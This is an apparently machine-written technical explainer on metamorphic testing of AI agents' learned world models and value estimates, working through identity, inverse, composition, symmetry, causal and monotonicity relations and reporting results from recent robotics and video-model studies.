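# Metamorphic relations as tests of the world models and value estimates inside AI agents

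## What is a metamorphic relation, and what can it test inside an agent?

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for finding errors in a program when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, runs the program again and compares the two outputs with the expected relationship. A metamorphic relation is the rule that connects the correct outputs. The technique dates from 1998, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it.

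An AI agent that plans ahead is an appealing candidate for metamorphic testing. It uses a learned model to predict what its actions would lead to, and often a learned estimate of how much reward would follow. Most of these predictions concern actions the agent never takes, so there are no observed outcomes to check them against.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. A tester can check a sorted list of ten names by reading it, but many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) traces this problem to a 1982 article by Weyuker and gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the links in the returned route exist, but checking that no shorter route exists in a sizeable network means solving the same problem the program was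 written to solve.

The tester still knows how some of the distances must relate. If the links run both ways, the shortest distance from a to c equals the shortest distance from c to a. If the shortest route passes through b, the distances from a to b and from b to c must add up to the distance from a to c. Chen and colleagues planted an error in such a program, and it returned a distance of 34 from c to a. They exposed the error by running the program again from a to c and on each leg of the route, without needing the true distance.

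The oracle problem is severe for learned systems. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) cite Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would write such programs if they already had the right answers. Little testing research covered agents at that point. Of the 144 papers in the survey, about 120 tested supervised learning and only one tested reinforcement learning, the branch in which a system learns actions from rewards.

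### The definition, and a worked example

Write f for the function that a program ought to compute. A metamorphic relation consists of a condition P on two or more inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, such that

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, use a slightly more general form, a single relation over all the inputs and outputs together. It covers cases like the route through b, where the tester needs the first output to build the next input. In their terms, the tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks the relation. This requires no labels, so one relation can serve for millions of tests.

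A program that computes sines should satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every angle x in radians. Here P is "the two inputs add up to π" and Q is "the two outputs are equal". Suppose the programmer used the approximation x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which works well near zero. The source input 1 gives 0.8417, and the follow-up input, π − 1 or about 2.1416, gives 0.8800. The outputs should be equal but differ by 0.0383, which exceeds any sensible tolerance (the largest difference the tester is willing to overlook). The tester has found a violation without needing a table of sines.

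The tester cannot determine from the relation alone which output is wrong. Here the true value is 0.8415, so nearly all of the error is in the follow-up output. The tester can conclude that at least one output is off by more than 0.019, because the two outputs have the same true value but differ by 0.0383.

A violation proves this only if the relation holds for the correct function and the follow-up input is the one the relation calls for. Both conditions are easy to ensure for sines but not for language, where a paraphrase can shift the meaning and two differently worded answers can both be fine. Terragni describes some 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2), with an average failure rate of 18%. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, meaning that they did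 not come from a fault in the model under test.

Passing a metamorphic test is only weak evidence that a program is correct. The faulty sine program satisfies another true relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), for every x, because each term of its approximation changes sign when x does. It returns 10.2 at x = 5 and −10.2 at x = −5, which satisfies the relation, but both values are wrong because sine always lies between −1 and 1. The tests miss any error that leaves every tested relation satisfied, and learned models can have such errors too.

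### The parts of an agent

Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact description of an agent that plans with learned parts. For each action under consideration, the computation runs like this:

1. An encoder turns the current state of the environment into a latent state, a vector of numbers that stands for the situation inside the agent.
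2. A dynamics network takes the latent state and the action and predicts the next latent state.
3. From that prediction, a reward network estimates the immediate reward r, and a value network estimates v, the total reward still to come.
4. A planner scores the action as r + γv, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later reward count for less. It then compares the scores.

Suppose γ is 0.9. Going left has r = 1 and v = 10, for a score of 10. Going right has r = 2 and v = 8.5, for a score of 9.65, so the agent goes left. If the true value on the left is 9, the correct score is 9.1 and the agent has picked the worse action. It can make this mistake even if its dynamics and reward networks are perfect.

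To predict further ahead, the agent repeatedly feeds the dynamics network's output back into the network. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout.

The correct value of a state depends on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the standard definition of value as the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onwards, given the policy the agent follows from there. A change of policy can therefore change the correct value even when the state and the laws of motion stay the same.

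Researchers disagree about how much of this to call a world model. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil use the term for all four networks. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it only for the part that predicts how the world changes, and exclude encoders, policies, reward models and value functions taken alone. The narrower sense is better for testing because the correctness of a predicted next state depends only on the world, while the correctness of a value estimate also depends on a reward and a policy.

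Every part of an agent is a function from inputs to outputs, so in principle every part can have its own metamorphic relations. For example, if a symmetrical robot's surroundings and action are mirrored left to right, the correct prediction of the next scene is mirrored too. A tester can also ignore the agent's internal parts and check only whether its chosen action is mirrored, which is easier to set up but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can grow or vanish as they pass through a learned system, which makes the fault harder to locate. An agent's value network may violate a relation while the agent still picks the right action, either by luck or because the next-best action had a much lower estimated value.

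### Images, latent states and text

What the model predicts decides what a tester can compare.

Some models, such as Genie 4, predict images. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Genie 4 in *Genie 4* (2026) on 27 October. A user moves through a generated world and changes it by typing, and the model produces what comes next in real time. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists limitations that include visual details and objects drifting as a simulation continues, and sessions lasting only about a minute. A person can at least see these faults. Wang and colleagues note that a model working in pixels may use up its capacity on texture and lighting.

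Other models predict latent states without generating images. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of these models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A frozen encoder turns camera images into vectors, and the model predicts the vectors for the next moment. Given an image of the goal, the planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the encoding of that image. It uses no value network, so there are no value estimates to test. Latent prediction also takes much less computing time. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an earlier model of this type needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes.

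Tests on latent states take less compute to run, but their results are harder to check. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the world, since the two need not correspond one to one. A tester may therefore know what mirroring does to a room without knowing what it should do to a vector of 1,664 numbers. Zhu also describes a degenerate encoder that returns the same vector for every input. The dynamics network can then predict the next latent state perfectly, but the agent learns nothing useful. This encoder would also pass every test that requires two latent states to be equal.

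World models can also predict text. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what a terminal, web page or phone app will return after an agent's next command, with screens written as structured text. It was trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Text is easy to compare, but it can leave out important changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing informative. A relation about deletion would therefore need a further command, such as listing the directory, to produce output that can be checked.

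### What recordings leave unchecked

Researchers usually test a world model by holding back some recordings from training and measuring how far the model's predictions are from what happened next. This is a good check, and Zholus and colleagues found that the error of their rollouts on held-out recordings was strongly correlated with how well the robot's planning worked. But that result concerns average error on recorded behaviour, and a planner mostly uses the model to predict the results of actions unlike those in the recordings.

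A recording contains only one action at each moment. If the robot pushed the cup, no frame shows what would have happened if it had grasped the cup instead, yet the planner has to compare the two. Value estimates have the same problem during training. *Successive Convexification* notes that an update using the best available action would query actions that are not in the data.

Longer plans make this worse. With ten possible actions, there are a trillion possible twelve-step plans, while RoboJEPA's training mixture, large by the standards of robotics, has about 2.9 million episodes. After the first step of a rollout, the model also works from its own prediction instead of a recorded state, and that prediction may not match any recorded situation, or even any possible one. Text models likewise add each predicted observation to the history they use to predict the next. Zholus and colleagues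 train their model on its own rollouts to make it robust to its own errors, which should help, but only along action sequences that the robots in the recordings followed.

Metamorphic relations need no recorded outcome, so a tester can apply them to an action that no robot took, or forty steps into a rollout. This is the main argument for using them on agents, but it is weaker for imagined states. If a latent vector corresponds to no possible situation, it is unclear what the laws of physics require of the next one, and a violation may show only that the rollout had already gone wrong.

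### Unknowable answers and expensive ones

Zheng and colleagues describe expected outputs that may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain. For agents, it is useful to distinguish the outputs that are unknown from those that are impractical to obtain.

In a simulator that the tester can reset, finding the outcome of an untried action takes only computing time. The tester can also estimate the value of a state under a fixed policy by restoring the state, running the policy many times, and averaging the rewards. On a physical robot, the same experiment may take a week and break a gripper, and Zhu notes that real environments may offer no inexpensive way to reset and try again. The Qwen team mentions irreversible operations. A command to wipe a company's only copy of its records, for instance, has a definite result, but no tester would run it to observe that result.

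Other answers cannot be obtained at all. Nobody can replay last Tuesday's traffic to see what braking a second earlier would have done, and a latent state has no correct value outside the encoder that defines it.

When true outcomes are difficult but possible to obtain, measuring some of them directly is an alternative to using metamorphic relations. A tester can also combine the two, using a few measured outcomes, or anchor measurements, to settle questions that the relations leave open. One good reason to use relations even with a fast simulator, where true outcomes are easy to obtain, is to find out whether violations go together with real errors before relying on them where true outcomes are unavailable.

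### One run or two

Some useful checks need no follow-up input. For example, a tester can check a program that solves systems of equations by substituting its solution back into the equations. Chen and colleagues used this case to show what a second run adds. Their faulty program correctly solved a system of three equations, returning (0, 0, ⅓), so substitution finds nothing wrong. They then swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, but the program reported that no solution existed.

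The standard single-run property for world models is conservation of energy, which means that total energy should stay constant along a rollout of a frictionless system. The boundary between single-run properties and metamorphic relations is a little blurry, because one rollout calls the dynamics network many times, so comparing energy across steps compares several of its outputs. In practice, a test is metamorphic if the tester has to construct a second starting input.

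The two kinds of check catch different errors. A model of a puck sliding across a level, frictionless table might get the speed exactly right but bend every path slightly to the left. Energy is constant in every rollout, so the energy check passes. Mirroring the starting position and velocity should mirror the path, making it bend right, but the model bends it left again and so violates the mirror relation. A model that slows every puck by the same amount satisfies the mirror relation, because its mirrored rollouts agree, but a single rollout is enough for the energy check to catch the error.

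## Which relations must a correct model of the dynamics satisfy?

The mirror relation that caught the bending puck is one of several that a tester can apply to a model's dynamics. Write f(s, a) for the state that the model predicts when the agent takes action a in state s. Most of the relations below hold in an empty room and break down near a wall, in traffic or when a glass shatters, where even a perfect model would violate them, so a tester needs the conditions as much as the formulas. (Many video models draw a slightly different future each time. The formulas then apply to the spread of predictions instead of a single one.)

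### Doing nothing, and undoing an action

The simplest relation concerns the null action, e, in which the agent does nothing:

f(s, e) = s.

A zero command should leave the predicted state unchanged if nothing in the scene is already moving and nothing else is about to act on it. A correct model of a busy street breaks this relation at every step, because the traffic keeps moving while the agent waits. The tester also needs to know what a zero command does to the machine. For example, a command of zero speed stops a wheeled robot, but a command of zero torque may let a raised arm drop.

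One remedy is to compare only the part of the state that the null action should preserve. *World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the camera's pose (its position and heading) from the generated video and compares only that. Passing cars then cause no violation unless they cause errors in the pose estimate. However, a model could pass this test even if it moved the furniture while the robot stood still.

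The next relation concerns an action and its inverse, a⁻¹, such as a metre forward and a metre back:

f(f(s, a), a⁻¹) = s.

This fails whenever the first action changes something the second cannot restore. If a robot's arm knocks a glass off a table and then swings back, a correct model predicts that the arm returns and the glass stays broken.

The relation can also fail when nothing is broken, if the actions are forces rather than displacements. Suppose a constant force brings a puck on a frictionless table from rest to 1 m/s in one second, and the opposite force then acts for another second. The puck is at rest again, but a metre from where it started.

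Walls cause a subtler failure. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, studied grid worlds small enough for a program to list every effect that a sequence of moves can have. They count two sequences as the same action if both lead to the same state from every starting point. In a two-by-two grid whose edges wrap around, there are only four distinct actions: staying put, moving vertically, moving horizontally and doing both. Adding a single wall raises the number to 26. Moving right and then left no longer always cancels, because an agent that steps right into the wall stays where it is, and the step left then takes it away from its starting cell.

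The agent can still get back to where it was from anywhere in that world, but not every action has a single inverse that works from every state. Another of their worlds is a ring with a movable block. In open space, a step left undoes a step right. If the step right pushed the block, though, a step left brings the agent back but leaves the block where it is. To undo the push, the agent can take three more steps right, which move the block the rest of the way round the ring. When Dean and colleagues replaced the block with something edible, no sequence of moves could bring it back once the agent had eaten it.

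An agent's actions provably form a group exactly when every action is possible in every state and has an inverse that does not depend on the state. Their structure also depends on how the software handles a blocked move. With the wall in place, there are 26 distinct actions if a blocked move counts as doing nothing, and 59 if the agent cannot select it at all. So a tester has to find out how the robot's controller handles a blocked command before deciding which relations are true.

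For navigation, Wang and colleagues avoid most problems with walls by taking a sequence of actions from a recording and appending the same actions, negated and in reverse order. The robot then returns along roughly the path it has just travelled, which should be clear if the scene is static.

### Combining actions

Identity and cancellation both fit into a larger structure. Suppose that any two actions can combine into a third, a₁ ∘ a₂, meaning "a₁, then a₂", and that there is a null action and an inverse for every action. With the usual rule that grouping does not matter, the actions then form a group. The theorem that Wang and colleagues state has three conditions, for all states and actions:

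- Compatibility: f(f(s, a₁), a₂) = f(s, a₁ ∘ a₂).
- Identity: f(s, e) = s.
- Inverse consistency: f(f(s, a), a⁻¹) = s.

A model that satisfies these relations is a group action on the states. Predicting any finite sequence of actions step by step therefore gives the same result as predicting their combined action in a single step. This follows from using compatibility to merge the first two actions, then merging the result with the third, and so on. So if two sequences have the same combined action and start from the same state, the model must predict the same final state for both.

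The inverse condition is redundant, because the other two imply it:

f(f(s, a), a⁻¹) = f(s, a ∘ a⁻¹) = f(s, e) = s.

The first step uses compatibility, the second uses the definition of an inverse, and the third uses identity. The argument also works when the relations hold only approximately. If a model violates compatibility by at most 3 cm and identity by at most 2 cm, it can violate the inverse relation by at most 5 cm. A larger error on the inverse test therefore proves that compatibility or identity fails by more than its limit, even if the tester never tested either one.

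The converse is false. Suppose a model predicts short moves correctly but never predicts a displacement of more than 1 m for a single action. It predicts no movement under the null action, and its predictions for forward and backward moves cancel. But its predictions for two moves of 1 m add up to 2 m, while it predicts only 1 m for one move of 2 m. The model therefore violates compatibility but satisfies the other two conditions.

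Even a model that ignores the action and always returns s satisfies all three. The theorem guarantees that a model's predictions are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about latent models. To fix this, it adds a second network that must recover the action from the latent states before and after it, which the network could not do if the model ignored its actions.

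*Sensorimotor World Models* also shows how much of this structure remains when some actions, such as breaking a glass, are irreversible. It assumes only that actions form a semigroup, meaning that they can be combined and the grouping does not matter. If the latent dynamics are right for every single step, they must then be right for combined actions. For a learned model, this holds only approximately and only near the training data, so a composition test far from the data may find errors that one-step tests on recordings cannot.

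It is harder for a tester to determine which action sequences have the same combined effect. Displacements in open space add up, but pushes often do not. Two half-strength pushes may fail to move a heavy crate because neither overcomes friction, while one full-strength push moves it. A correct model would predict this difference and therefore violate a relation that treats the two sequences as equivalent.

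### Moving and turning

Even displacements stop adding up once the robot turns. A pose on flat ground consists of a rotation R and a position p, and two motions combine as

(R₁, p₁) ∘ (R₂, p₂) = (R₁R₂, p₁ + R₁p₂).

The R₁ in front of p₂ is there because the robot makes its second move relative to its new heading. Order therefore matters.

Start a robot at the origin, facing along the x-axis. If it moves 1 m and then turns left by θ, it ends at (1, 0). If it turns first and then moves, it ends at (cos θ, sin θ), with the same final heading. The squared distance between the two endpoints is

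(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ = 2 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2),

so they are 2 sin(θ/2) metres apart. That is 1.41 m for a turn of 90 degrees and 0.087 m for a turn of 5 degrees. A tester who treated the two orders as equivalent would report a large violation by a perfect model at 90 degrees. At 5 degrees the discrepancy might pass as noise.

In their composition test, Wang and colleagues add up the forward, sideways and turning increments over a short stretch of a recording, then split the totals at random over the same number of steps. The source and follow-up sequences have equal totals, but even a perfect model may predict different endpoints for them. For example, the source might be "move 1 m, then turn by θ" and the follow-up "move half a metre and turn by θ/2, twice". The true endpoints are sin(θ/4) metres apart, which is 38 cm for 90 degrees and 2 cm for 5 degrees. They acknowledge this, describing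 the test as a local approximation and restricting it to windows of two, four or six steps with small rotations.

Their inverse test has the same weakness. It undoes a combined move-and-turn by negating its numbers, but the exact inverse of (R, p) is (Rᵀ, −Rᵀp), which also rotates the return move. A robot that moves 1 m while turning 5 degrees and then follows the negated command ends up 8.7 cm from its start. This distance is small compared with the error from a serious fault, but a tester who sets the tolerance below it will get false alarms.

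The composition formula also yields pairs of action sequences that end in exactly the same pose whatever the angle of the turn, so tests need not be limited to short windows. For example, "move 1 m forward, then turn 90 degrees left" ends in the same pose as "turn 90 degrees left, then slide 1 m to the right". A robot that can move sideways could do both, but a car could not. Wang and colleagues note that machines with limits of this kind, or in contact with objects, may need a richer description of their actions.

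Another relation concerns one action written in two ways. A gripper at 40 cm can be told to "go to 45 cm" or to "move 5 cm". The action is the same, so a model that accepts both notations should make the same prediction. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) tests whether two notations carry the same information. The test has to include the state, because converting between absolute and relative commands requires the current position. With the action alone, the conversion looked lossy, with an R² of 0.757 (1 would be perfect), but with the state included it reached 0.996. The same test rejected three of the four changes of notation that the paper had proposed. A tester who used those three as relations would have blamed models for errors caused by missing information.

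### Symmetry, and what a flip leaves out

If g is a transformation such as a rotation or a mirror image, a symmetric world satisfies

f(gs, ga) = g f(s, a).

The dynamics are equivariant under a transformation g, meaning that applying g to the state and the action transforms the next state in the same way. The tester has to work out what g does to the action as well as to the scene. Rotating a room leaves the command "forward" unchanged if the robot measures it from its own heading, but mirroring the room turns "left" into "right". Velocities must be transformed too. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) points out that a single frame does not show velocity, so its encoder takes a short history of frames. A tester would have to mirror every frame in that history.

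The relation holds because the laws of motion are the same in every direction. It fails if something that acts in a particular direction, such as gravity, is not transformed with the rest of the scene. Suppose a ball is released a metre above the floor, and the scene is then flipped vertically so that the floor becomes a ceiling with the ball below it. The relation requires the ball to rise towards the ceiling, but a correct model predicts that it falls away. Rotating the scene about a vertical axis avoids this problem because the direction of gravity relative to the scene stays the same.

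The rule of the road works the same way as gravity. Mirroring a German street puts its traffic on the left. The flip doesn't affect the mechanics of each car, but other drivers' behaviour depends on which side they are supposed to be on. A correct model of German traffic may predict that an oncoming car on the "wrong" side will brake or swerve back, while the relation requires it to continue normally. If the model takes the mirrored picture for a British street, normal driving is the right prediction. The true dynamics depend on both gravity and the rule of the road, but the tester cannot flip either because the model has no input for them.

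Symmetry is harder to test on latent states than the other relations are. Schmidt and colleagues write an ideal latent state as z = r(s), where r is an invertible change of coordinates not specified in advance. Identity, cancellation and composition all require two states to be equal, and equal states have equal encodings whatever r is. For symmetry, the tester must also know what mirroring does to z. The tester can decode the prediction into an image and mirror that, or estimate the effect from many pairs of encoded images and encoded mirror images, though the estimate adds its own errors. Distances between latent states also depend on the coordinates, so "nearly equal" has no fixed meaning even for the simpler relations.

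### Independence, and how causal graphs supply it

A distant object should not alter a local outcome. Let s and s′ be two states that differ only in something far away. Then

near part of f(s, a) = near part of f(s′, a).

The relation holds because most influences in everyday physics require contact, and objects take time to reach each other. That travel time roughly limits how long the relation lasts. If two objects are 3 m apart and neither can exceed 1 m/s, they cannot collide for 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps of a model that runs at ten steps per second. The relation fails sooner for influences that do not need contact. A correct model may predict that a car slows down because a traffic light a hundred metres ahead has changed, or that a person turns round because someone across the room has shouted. In images, moving a distant lamp changes nearby shadows.

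Causal graphs offer a systematic way to write such relations down. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. Clark, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs*, generate tests from a graph automatically:

1. Pick a variable x and an output y, and generate a random source input.
2. Make the follow-up input by giving x a new random value, while holding fixed any variables that could carry its effect to y indirectly.
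3. If the graph has an arrow from x to y, check that the two values of y differ. If it has no arrow, check that they are equal.

If a robot pushes a cup, a causal graph would have arrows to the cup's next position from the force of the push and the mass of the cup, but not from the cup's colour. The missing arrow gives the relation that recolouring the cup should not change its predicted path. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) gives an example from an epidemic simulator. Vaccinating elderly people first may change how many people catch the disease, but it should not change the maximum number of doses per person, because nobody receives more than two.

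The same paper recommends starting with every possible arrow and deleting one only when the tester is sure that there is no effect. Deleting an arrow assumes that the effect is exactly zero, which is a much stronger assumption than that there is some effect. When a test fails, either the program has a bug or the graph is wrong, so the tester has to examine both. Clark and colleagues write that a graph can only be as accurate as the developer's understanding of the system.

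This problem is worse for world models, because they often infer physical properties from appearance. Colour has no effect on how far a cup slides, but it can be good evidence of what the cup is made of. If a tester recolours a steel cup brown, a model may reasonably infer that the cup is wooden and therefore lighter, and predict a longer slide. The tester has unintentionally changed the evidence about the cup's mass. If the model received the mass as an explicit input, the new colour would not justify a different prediction.

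The relations that come from arrows have a different weakness, because an arrow means that some change in x can alter y, not that every change will. Raising a push on a heavy crate from 1 newton to 2 may leave it where it was, so the tester should try many values before concluding that a model ignores force. The group's open-source tool, Causal Testing Framework, calls the two kinds of relation ShouldCause and ShouldNotCause in its documentation (*causal_testing.testing.metamorphic_relation*). A ShouldCause relation would at least expose the model that returns the same state whatever the action.

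Neither kind constrains the size of an effect, so a model with twice the correct friction still has all the right arrows. Faults in the arrows seem to be common in ordinary software. Of 395 bugs in a collection from open-source Java projects, Clark and colleagues count 228 whose repairs included a change to the causal structure. Neural networks may not go wrong in the same proportions.

For a rollout, the tester can copy the graph once for each time step. Because no arrow can run backwards in time, two sequences that share their first ten actions must also share their first ten predicted states. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a generated video in which a glass shatters before anything hits it. A model that predicts one step at a time satisfies this relation automatically, since it has not yet received the later actions, but a model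 that generates a whole clip at once from the full list of actions can violate it.

### Stronger pushes, and one set of physical constants

A causal graph cannot express the rule that a stronger push moves an object at least as far. Write d(F) for the distance that the object moves after a push of strength F. If F₂ ≥ F₁, then

d(F₂) ≥ d(F₁).

A harder push must move an object at least as far as a weaker one. It need not move the object farther, because both pushes may be too weak to overcome friction. The pushes must have the same direction, duration and point of contact, and the path must be clear. Chen and Zhu list this kind of monotonicity among the properties that researchers now measure automatically in rollouts, together with object permanence and consistent contact.

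The relation can fail if the path isn't clear. A block that leaves the pusher at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.3, a block that starts at 1 m/s slides 17 cm and one that starts at 2 m/s slides 68 cm. But if there is a springy wall 40 cm from the start, the faster block bounces back 28 cm and stops 12 cm from its starting point, which is closer than the slower block. A correct model predicts this and so breaks the relation. Pushing high up on a tall box can also break it, because a hard push may tip the box over instead of sliding it.

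Monotonicity is also fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose the model predicts slides of 17 cm at 1 m/s and 34 cm at 2 m/s. The faster block goes further and each prediction looks reasonable, but the first implies μ = 0.3 and the second μ = 0.6, so they cannot both be right for the same block on the same table.

He, Ding and Yang (2026), in *OneWorld*, turn this into a test. A simulator replays each action with candidate values w for quantities such as mass and friction. Let ℓₖ(w) be the average distance between the model's predicted path for action k and the simulated one. For K actions from the same starting state, they compute

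E_ind = the mean over k of min ℓₖ(w), with a separate w for each action,

E_shared = the minimum over w of the mean of ℓₖ(w), with one w for all actions.

The difference, E_shared − E_ind, is the shared-world gap. It cannot be negative, because requiring a single w cannot improve the fit. In the example, using only the final positions, separate values of μ fit both slides perfectly, so E_ind is zero. The best single value is 0.6, which misses the slower slide by 8.5 cm and gives a gap of about 4 cm. He and colleagues report both errors along with the gap. Without the errors, a model whose predictions fit no physics at all could look good because sharing one w made the fit no worse.

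Some actions reveal more than others. A push that fails to move a cube shows only that friction is above some level, while a hard push may allow a close estimate. A tester who estimated μ separately from each prediction and required the estimates to match would therefore wrongly flag correct models. The learned score that He and colleagues use for training deals with this by combining the probability distributions over physical properties that the different actions imply. An action that adds nothing to what the initial image already showed leaves the score unchanged.

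The predictions also don't need to determine mass and friction separately. A sharp blow that delivers momentum J gives a block of mass m a speed of J/m, so the block slides a distance of J²/(2m²μg). Doubling the mass and dividing the friction coefficient μ by four gives the same distance. The relation requires only that some pair of values fits every prediction, and that pair can be wrong. If a model overestimates friction by the same factor for every push, the gap is zero. Exposing the error would take an anchor measurement, such as one real push with a known force on a block of known mass.

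This test assumes more than the others do. The mirror relation can work without any equation of motion, but the shared-world gap depends on a simulator with the right equations and the right list of unknowns. If the left half of a table is bare wood and the right half is covered with a cloth, pushes to the left and right meet different friction. A correct model would then show a gap, because the simulator allows only one value of μ.

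## What have such relations found in learned world models?

Current video world models break even the simplest of these relations. The view drifts when the command is to stand still, and the camera does not return to its starting position after a move and its reverse. The size of these faults is harder to measure because the models produce images, while the relations concern positions, speeds and forces. Most of the studies therefore use a program to estimate those quantities from the generated video, and that program makes errors of its own.

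### Standing still, going back and taking another route

The most direct test is in *World Models as Group Actions*, where Wang and colleagues applied the identity, inverse and composition relations to two models that generate video from a moving robot's viewpoint. NWM, a navigation model with about a billion parameters, works from the last four frames. DIAMOND is a model of Atari games that they adapted to navigation. Their main dataset, RECON, holds about 40 hours of outdoor driving by a small wheeled robot.

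The test has three steps:

1. Take the opening frames from a held-out recording and generate a video under the actions that the relation calls for.
2. Run DROID-SLAM, an off-the-shelf program that works out a camera's path from the way the picture changes, to estimate the robot's position and heading in each frame.
3. Compare the two poses that ought to match. The error is the distance between the positions plus a weighted difference between the headings.

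For identity, the two poses come from before and after a pause of one, three or five time steps. For the inverse relation, they come from before and after an excursion and its reversal. For composition, they come from the ends of two separate videos whose actions add up to the same total. These tests use only the opening frames and a realistic list of actions from the recording, not the recorded outcome.

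These are the average errors on RECON, where a correct model would score close to zero in every column:

| Model | Identity | Inverse | Composition | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 2.47 | 2.38 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| DIAMOND, after training on the relations | 2.25 | 2.16 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| NWM | 2.10 | 2.29 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| NWM, after training on the relations | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

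The scores are useful for comparing models, but they mix a length with an angle, so an error of 2 does not mean that the robot drifted 2 metres. They also vary a lot. The standard deviation of NWM's identity error is 0.99, nearly half the mean.

Oddly, standing still is about as hard for these models as going out and coming back. This is probably because the recordings mostly show moving robots, so a model can predict them well by continuing to change the view. Longer pauses did not always produce more drift. Wang and colleagues suggest that a longer string of zero commands may be a clearer signal that nothing should move. Inverse errors tended to grow with the length of the excursion, as one would expect.

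NWM's mean error was much higher on two other datasets that show robots moving among people, at 4.52 on SCAND and 5.00 on HuRoN. The higher errors don't necessarily mean that NWM models motion less well there, since passers-by can also cause errors in a program that estimates the camera's path. NWM also had far less training data for SCAND, with 484 segments against 9,468 for RECON.

### Running the same input twice

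Both models generate a different future each time, so some of the difference between two videos is due to chance. To measure it, Wang and colleagues generated five videos from the same opening frames with the same actions, and averaged the distance between the recovered paths. On RECON, NWM's average distance was 0.65 over 16 frames and 1.52 over 64, while DIAMOND's was 0.89 and 2.48. On HuRoN, NWM's average distance rose from 0.98 to 5.13.

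A correct model of an uncertain world may well predict different scenery on each run, but it should predict the same path for the robot, because the actions in these datasets are displacements, which fix the path. About half of NWM's spread on RECON disappears when the paths are lined up to remove overall drift. The remaining spread, 0.32 at 16 frames and 0.62 at 64, reflects differences in the shape of the path.

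The composition test compares two separately generated videos, so chance variation would probably produce part of NWM's 0.79 even if the two lists of actions were identical. The identity error of 2.10 is more than three times the 16-frame spread, even though the pauses last five steps at most, so chance variation of this size is unlikely to explain the drift. The comparison is rough, since one number averages over a whole path and the other compares two moments.

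Errors in DROID-SLAM might explain some of the measured motion. The obvious control is to measure how much motion the program reports in real footage from a parked robot. Wang and colleagues don't give this figure, so the absolute size of the violations is uncertain. The comparisons between models are more reliable because the same program measured all of them.

### Training a model on the relations

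Wang and colleagues then used the relations as a training signal. Estimating poses during training would have taken more memory than they had, so they compared latent states instead. To train on identity, for example, they penalised the squared distance between the latent states before and after a pause. Each training batch used one of the three relations, over action segments of at most four steps. They built every action sequence from existing recordings, so they needed no new ones.

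After extra training on these relations, NWM's combined error fell from 1.73 to 1.50, or about 13%, so most of the measured violation remained. Composition improved most, by 24%, and identity least, by 7%. The spread of repeated runs at 64 frames fell from 1.52 to 1.28. With the same extra training but without the relations, the spread was 1.47, so the extra training alone accounts for little of the gain.

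They also trained on one relation at a time. Training on composition alone reduced the inverse error from 2.29 to 2.08, which fits the earlier result that composition and identity together imply the inverse relation. Training on identity alone left the composition error at 0.79.

A model can also reduce its violations in an undesirable way, by responding less to its actions. Wang and colleagues compared the generated frames with the recorded ones and found a slightly closer match after the training, with the signal-to-noise ratio rising from 13.86 to 14.29 decibels. This counts against that explanation, because a model that had stopped generating movement would probably have matched recordings of a moving robot less well. However, the improvement is small, and this comparison is the only part of the study that used recorded data as ground truth.

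### Out and back, compared by pixel

A tester can also compare the frames directly, without estimating pose. In *MIND*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) sent models along ten short paths and back, with each move or turn lasting 24 frames. The frames from the way back should match those from the way out, so the test needs no ground-truth footage. The score is the mean squared pixel difference between the two sets of frames.

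They compared Matrix-Game 2.0, an open-source model, with their own model, MIND-World. In first-person view, with a starting image but no earlier video as context, Matrix-Game 2.0 did slightly better, with an error of 0.0306 against 0.0359. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these numbers suggest, the typical pixel was off by 17% of the full range for Matrix-Game 2.0 and 19% for MIND-World, which are both large errors.

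One of the ten paths goes left and then right, back to the start. Ye and colleagues show that Matrix-Game 2.0 stayed in place when it should have moved left, then moved right and stopped far from the start. MIND-World moved left but did not return all the way. Neither model passes, but Matrix-Game 2.0, which followed only half of the instructions, has the better average score.

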